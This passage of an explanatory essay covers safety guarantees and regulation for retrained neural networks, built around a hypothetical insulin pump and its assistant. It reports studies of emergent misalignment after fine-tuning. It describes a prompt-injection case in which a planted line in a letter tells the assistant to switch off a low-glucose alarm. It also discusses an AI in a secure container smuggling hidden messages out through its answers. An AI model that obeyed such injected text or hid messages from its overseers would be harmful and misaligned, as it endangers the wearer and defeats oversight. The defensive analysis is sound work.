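| Original | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Steered, one method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Steered, another method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it had been originally, but about a fifth to a quarter of its replies were still misaligned.

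According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including one that adds only a tiny adjustment to the weights. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on the questions asked, and a fine-tuned model may give bad answers only because it has become less capable. The paper's benchmark therefore compares each harmful fine-tune with a matched harmless one, and measures capability and coherence separately.

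### Attempts to make safety last

The best result comes from the persona study, which found that four unrelated kinds of bad training data drew on the same few directions in the model's internal values. These directions existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

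That is strong evidence about the cause, but it isn't a certificate. The 0.0% comes from a finite set of questions, and the defence works only if whoever fine-tunes the model applies it. Blocking the same directions in the weight updates made no difference, and neither did editing the weights afterwards. This doesn't rule out a certified weight region for a whole language model, but it suggests that finding the right region could be hard. (Certified classifiers on top of frozen language models avoid the problem, because the language model itself never changes.)

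Other attempts have achieved less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned in general. Retraining on harmless data can undo some of the damage. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), it lowered the misalignment score of a reply about a picture from 95 to 55, but the new reply still contained stereotypes.

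### What can hold for any weights

Designers can still restrict what the surrounding software does with the model's output. Three such restrictions have proofs that never mention the weights.

A formal grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings of text are valid. For example, the assistant's commands to the pump might have to be "no change", "normal", or "exercise" followed by a whole number of minutes from 1 to 240. The program that picks tokens enforces these rules.

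1. Before each token, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid command, and excludes the rest.
2. It picks the highest-scoring token that remains.
3. It lets the command end only when the text is valid as it stands.

A valid command is possible at the start, and no step removes that possibility. So every finished command is valid whatever scores the network gives, just as a clipped dose stays within its limits whatever the network outputs. The proof also needs a length limit that no valid command exceeds, because otherwise the program might cut one off halfway.

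A valid command may still be the wrong one. If the wearer's message is unclear, the network may give its highest score to a question, which the grammar doesn't allow. The program then picks the most likely valid command, which is a good reason to include "no change" among the valid commands. Restricting output with a grammar works much less well for conversation. A grammar can exclude "Take ten more units now" but may still allow "ten extra units would help", which means nearly the same thing. Allowing only sentences that a doctor has approved would solve this, but the assistant would then hardly be general-purpose.

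**Fixed permissions.** The model can act only by writing a request to use a tool, which a separate program carries out. If that program accepts only requests on a fixed list, and the model can't bypass it, the model can't cause any other action, whatever its weights. For example, the assistant may be able to read the glucose log and switch on exercise mode but have no tool for delivering insulin.

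The proof shows which actions are possible, but not whether they are wise. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an assistant allowed to read the glucose log and send messages could send the log to a stranger. A tool that runs arbitrary code makes the rest of the list almost meaningless, unless the code runs in an environment that has its own limits.

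*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes checking each action as it happens as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. But the guarantees from these checks cover only one or a few steps. In an experiment highlighted in the survey, models carried out transactions for customers, and blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to a safely completed task. An agent that gets nothing done can be safe but useless, like the pump that never delivers insulin.

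An ordinary language model reads a request and any untrusted text that comes with it as one text, so the untrusted text can influence its decisions. Suppose the wearer of a device with a low-glucose alarm asks its assistant to summarise a letter and set a reminder for the appointment in it. If someone has added a line to the letter telling the assistant to switch off the alarm, the model might obey.

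A safer design uses two models. The planner sees only the wearer's request $q$ and writes a fixed list of steps. The reader sees the letter $t$ but has no tools, and can only fill in blanks such as the date. If $a_\theta(q, t)$ is the sequence of tools used, then

$$a_\theta(q, t) = a_\theta(q, t') \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and all letters } t, t'.$$

This holds because the letter never reaches the planner. Nobody has to train either model to recognise an attack.

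The letter can still affect what goes into the blanks, so the reminder may have the wrong date. The planner could also produce a bad plan without any outside influence. And some requests require the text to influence the actions, such as when the wearer asks the assistant to follow the doctor's instructions in the letter. The fixed plan then either fails or has to allow a choice, based on the letter, among a few steps that the designers consider safe.

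### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build much more powerful systems around similar restrictions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The pump's runtime filter is a small example. Its world model is that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL, and its specification is that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL.

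In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proofs were the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence and that such proofs would soon be technically feasible.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson's August 2024 response to both papers, mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but that didn't prove it would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Harm to people is even harder to model. In 2022, simulating a single minimal cell for 20 minutes was at the limit of what researchers could do, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it isn't clear whose mind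 the model should include.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a related objection in a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also called the weights of large models "completely intractable to reason about".

Nora Ammann replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a world model can be imprecise as long as it never leaves out anything that could happen. To show that a virus can't infect people, for example, researchers could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a body. They would reject every virus for which they couldn't rule out entry, which would also block some useful gene therapies.

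I find that reply only partly convincing for DNA. It replaces an impossible calculation with one that might become possible, but it does so by narrowing the specification. A DNA sequence can do harm without being a virus, for instance by coding for a toxin.

Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Its guarantees also don't concern the weights of large models. It suits well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. A powerful AI would propose solutions from inside a secure container, and only verified solutions would leave it. Even a correct solution could carry a hidden message if the AI can choose among several, so Ammann suggests also proving that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only submit it or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

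In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware", asked for a demonstration, and argued that monitoring a system during use would be pointless if its guarantee were believable. The last objection is weak because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal when that model is wrong. Another commenter asked a harder question, about how much economically valuable work consists of tasks with a provably correct and unique answer. Nobody in the exchange gave an estimate.

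Learned world models would also bring back the problem of training data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions don't make such a model safe, and that the model's errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates. Ammann wants world models that people can read and check, containing at most small neural networks.

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple led it until spring 2026, when Ammann took over. It originally included £18 million for training specialised AI systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models improved so quickly that training specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile, and the money went to tools for modelling and proof instead. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded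 AI*, Ammann writes that countries have become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

### What cheap proofs change

Critics used to have another strong argument, that proofs took experts years to write. In mid-2025, the best model on one verified programming benchmark completed 3.6% of the proofs in a single attempt, according to *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*.

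Such proofs have since become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how the company's language model, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The Russian software news site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs show the compiled programs don't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, and that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

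The program that enforces restrictions on a language model, such as a grammar or a list of permissions, is ordinary software with a short specification, so an AI could prove it correct, and prove it again after every change. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an account by one specialist working with a fleet of AI agents, concludes that verification now saves more effort than it takes. Where a new proof takes so little effort, a certificate that covers all future versions is less valuable.

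Some weights make the assistant say "Take ten more units now", so no prover can show that none do, however little compute a proof takes. A particular set of weights may never produce that sentence, and a short proof of this might exist, but nobody knows how to find one for a large model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proof for card numbers relied on the network having very few possible states, and no such structure is known in a language model that holds conversations.

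Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, suggests having AI write ordinary programs with proofs and using those instead of the network. This could work for the pump's dosing rule, but it would work for the assistant only if someone could write a conventional program that converses equally well. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

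The remaining obstacle is deciding what to prove. Claude's specifications for the 123 libraries came from existing tests, which defined what counts as a failure. "Never gives dangerous advice" has no comparable definition. Wayne (2026) makes the same point in *What TLA+ can and can't check* about a popular tool for checking software designs, whose language can't express some properties.

AI can draft specifications too, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that translations from ordinary language into formal language usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. Suppose the manufacturer asks for a rule that the assistant "never recommends more than 5 units an hour". A model might turn this into a limit on each message. An assistant that recommends 3 units in one message and 3 more ten minutes later would exceed the hourly limit but satisfy the model's rule, and a computer could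 check the proof and find no mistakes.

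## What regulators accept when a deployed model changes

A proof that every version of a network is safe doesn't give anyone permission to sell it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) describes certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body checks whether a system complies with regulations. The body usually assesses one fixed version, because the evidence in the application comes from that version.

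In May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared CamAPS FX, a phone app that reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump, based partly on ten randomised studies. Each study used either version 0.3.71 of the algorithm, the one going on sale, or version 0.3.46, which works identically, according to the decision summary in Innolitics' *Software as a Medical Device, Therapeutic, PCCP, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric*. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after its release, notes that manufacturers generally lock their models once they are authorised.

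This system is poorly suited to monthly retraining. FDA received the application for Diabeloop's insulin controller, DBLG2, on 14 April 2025 and cleared the device on 19 December (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2025). If every monthly update to the hypothetical pump took that long to review, eight more would be waiting by the time FDA decided on the first.

### FDA's change control plans

A US manufacturer must normally file a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews and authorises together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) sets out three parts for such a plan.

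- The description of modifications lists each planned change. For the pump, it might be "retrain the weights every month on the wearer's last twelve months of readings, with the same architecture and inputs".
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks, fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

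A plan can cover retraining that improves performance, new sources of the same kind of input (such as another model of glucose sensor), or better results for a patient group that was rare in the original data. The device must keep its intended use. FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

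FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission is. In one, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings to work better for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer may release the new version without asking FDA if adverse events and patient outcomes meet the plan's acceptance criteria. But if it has to depart from the planned method of establishing the correct answers for the test cases, it needs a new application, even though the plan listed this change. In another example, the manufacturer finds that software for detecting when a patient becomes unstable can predict instability after retraining. The manufacturer can't add that claim to the product without a new application.

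FDA authorises the plan before anyone has trained the later versions, so it is approving a procedure for testing them. A class-level certificate covers every dataset in advance, whereas an authorised plan allows the manufacturer to release a retrained network only if that network passes the agreed tests. If the network fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the protocol should require the manufacturer to record it and withhold the update. As with Seldonian algorithms, a network can pass and still cause a harm that the tests don't measure.

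### An update made under a plan

The Fibresolve program analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program's developers used the plan to make version 2, adding a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If these data are missing, the program uses version 1.

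The developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 recognised 34 of the 83 and version 2 recognised 37. Version 2 also correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. The plan required evidence that neither rate had fallen by more than ten percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of cases recognised ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the update passed.

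With that margin, a somewhat worse version could also pass, given enough test cases. Small losses could then add up over several updates, so FDA has good reason to recommend comparing each new version with the original as well as the latest. Using the same 300 patients made the comparison between versions more precise, but reusing them for many new candidates would weaken the test.

The update also changed the architecture, so a class-level certificate for version 1 wouldn't have covered version 2. The test could work for both versions because it depended only on the program's answers.

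Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues called this a possible missed opportunity and concluded that manufacturers face barriers nobody has yet identified. DBLG2 has an authorised plan, but its entry in FDA's database doesn't list the changes the plan covers.

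### Pumps that update themselves

The FDA will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, without a person reviewing each one. It warns that automatic updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. A class-level certificate could supply such boundaries. For example, the pump's three dosing rules would hold after any automatic update.

Testing whether the new doses are good is much harder. FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. This works for a scan reader that many hospitals share. But if a pump adapts to one wearer, other people's records are weak evidence of whether the new doses suit that wearer. The wearer's own past readings aren't enough either, because they were recorded under the old doses.

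One way around this would be to treat the training algorithm $A$ as the product, instead of a single $f_\theta$, and test it on many people. CamAPS FX is a partial precedent. Its algorithm is adaptive, meaning that it adjusts itself to the wearer, and FDA cleared it as a fixed version based on studies of users' glucose. The pump's manufacturer could likewise run a trial in which the network retrains every month in hundreds of wearers, and then lock the training program, the architecture and the limits.

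It's unclear whether the FDA would accept this for a neural network. Its guidance treats automatic changes to an AI model as modifications, so the agency would probably want a change control plan as well. The trial would still be valuable evidence for that plan, and the class-level certificate would cover rare datasets that the trial didn't include.

### Aviation starts with frozen models

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes between learned AI, whose training ends before release, and learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The main standard now in preparation covers only learned AI. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it and will name it ARP6983 and ED-324.

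*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE at an FAA meeting, describes a standard whose first edition covers only supervised learning that finishes before deployment. Manufacturers can't use the standard for functions above assurance level C, which excludes those whose failure could be expected to kill people. One slide reads, "Once deployed, an ML model is software." Under this approach, every retrained network is new software that has to qualify again.

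If aviation rules applied to the pump, it would therefore be out of scope, both because it learns in use and because an overdose can be fatal. No proof about its architecture would change that. SCANN, the jet-engine controller designed to learn in flight, would also be out of scope. ASTM's F3269 is more promising for a learning system, because it requires proof about the filter around the network rather than the network itself.

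The standard is also late. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and expected to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027, and the committee plans to cover more techniques in a second edition.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's current guidance, a concept paper, covers "Level 1 & 2" machine learning, meaning systems that assist people or work with them as a team. A controller that learned and acted without a person would go beyond those levels.

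Aviation engineers have generally presented the restriction to frozen models as a starting point. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a group that included Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, called it "a reasonable first step towards certification". The paper treated even a frozen network as hard to certify, because engineers are used to certifying software whose behaviour follows from written instructions, whereas a network's behaviour comes mostly from data and its training involves chance.

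### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, the resulting changes are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

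*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description has to be. The pump's manufacturer might write that the weights may take any value, since every value satisfies the three dosing rules. That would describe every possible change to the network, but probably not well enough, because the exemption covers predetermined changes to the system "and its performance", and the three rules don't require good glucose control. The manufacturer would do better to add a minimum level of glucose control and a test for it, making the document much like an FDA plan.

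A change that is exempt under the AI Act may still count as significant under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell static models. The reform would add change control plans to the regulation, but these would help only with changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. Foreseeing changes is often difficult for new kinds of AI.

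Under the original timetable, the AI Act's high-risk rules would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028, so manufacturers need to check which date is in force.

### Which tests a proof could replace

FDA wants each modified version to meet the specifications the change was meant to affect and to keep meeting the others. A class-level certificate is most useful for the specifications the change was not meant to affect. Suppose the pump's plan requires a monthly test that the dose never exceeds 5 units an hour. If the architecture guarantees this for all weights, the test provides no further assurance. The manufacturer only has to confirm that the pump still runs the certified code and that the new weights stay within any caps in the proof, such as those that limit rounding errors. A computer can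 check both in seconds without patient data.

FDA's recommendations aren't binding, so a manufacturer could offer a proof in place of such a test if that approach satisfies the law. The table shows one way to divide the evidence for the pump, assuming the proofs are correct and cover the arithmetic the pump actually uses.

| Evidence | Repeat test it could replace | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
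| Dose, slope and sign limits built into the network | Tests of those same limits | Whether the doses suit the wearer |
| Stability proof that covers the learning rule | Tests for growing glucose swings | Whether the wearer's body still fits the proof's assumptions |
| Runtime filter | Tests that the network's doses can't cause low glucose | The filter's model and sensor, and whether glucose gets too high |
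| Certified weight region | Tests of the certified rule, or of average accuracy on the old task | Performance on new patients and new readings |
| Poisoning certificate or differential privacy | None | Everything, though it supports the claim that a few false records do little harm |
| Statistical bound on error | None, since it needs fresh data for each version | Whether future readings resemble the test data |

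None of this evidence replaces clinical data. The FDA created a category for automated insulin controllers in December 2019, and its special requirements include clinical results representative of the device's users. Manufacturers must also show that they have controlled every hazard and validated each control in the final design. A proof of the dose ceiling could be the evidence for one control against overdoses. It wouldn't help with a lost wireless connection, which CamAPS FX handles separately by returning the pump to a preset rate after about 30 minutes.

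### Who should release an update

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a change control plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". The FDA still allows for model changes to be released automatically, by people, or by a mixture of the two.

The best argument for a human decision is that tests cover only problems that someone anticipated. In FDA's example of the monitoring software, the manufacturer noticed an ability that none of the pass marks covered. An attentive person might likewise notice an unexpected harm, or realise that a wearer has become pregnant and no longer fits the plan's assumptions. Other safeguards may miss a model's gradual decline. According to *AEGIS*, FDA's adverse event database can't capture such a decline because it isn't a reportable event.

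But human review doesn't scale well. With 10,000 wearers and monthly updates, the manufacturer would have to approve 120,000 updates a year. Reviewers who see almost nothing but passing results are likely to start approving them without much thought. Review also causes delay, and a wearer whose needs have changed stays on the old doses until the update is approved.

A mixed rule could make the reviewers' job manageable. The pump could install an update automatically if the update passes its tests and changes the dose by no more than, say, 0.2 units an hour at any reading. Software can check this for every value the sensor reports. A person would review any larger change, and any series of small changes that together moved the dose by more than 0.2 units an hour from the last version a person approved. Without the limit on total change, twelve automatic updates in a year could move the dose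 by 2.4 units an hour, almost half of the pump's range, without human review.
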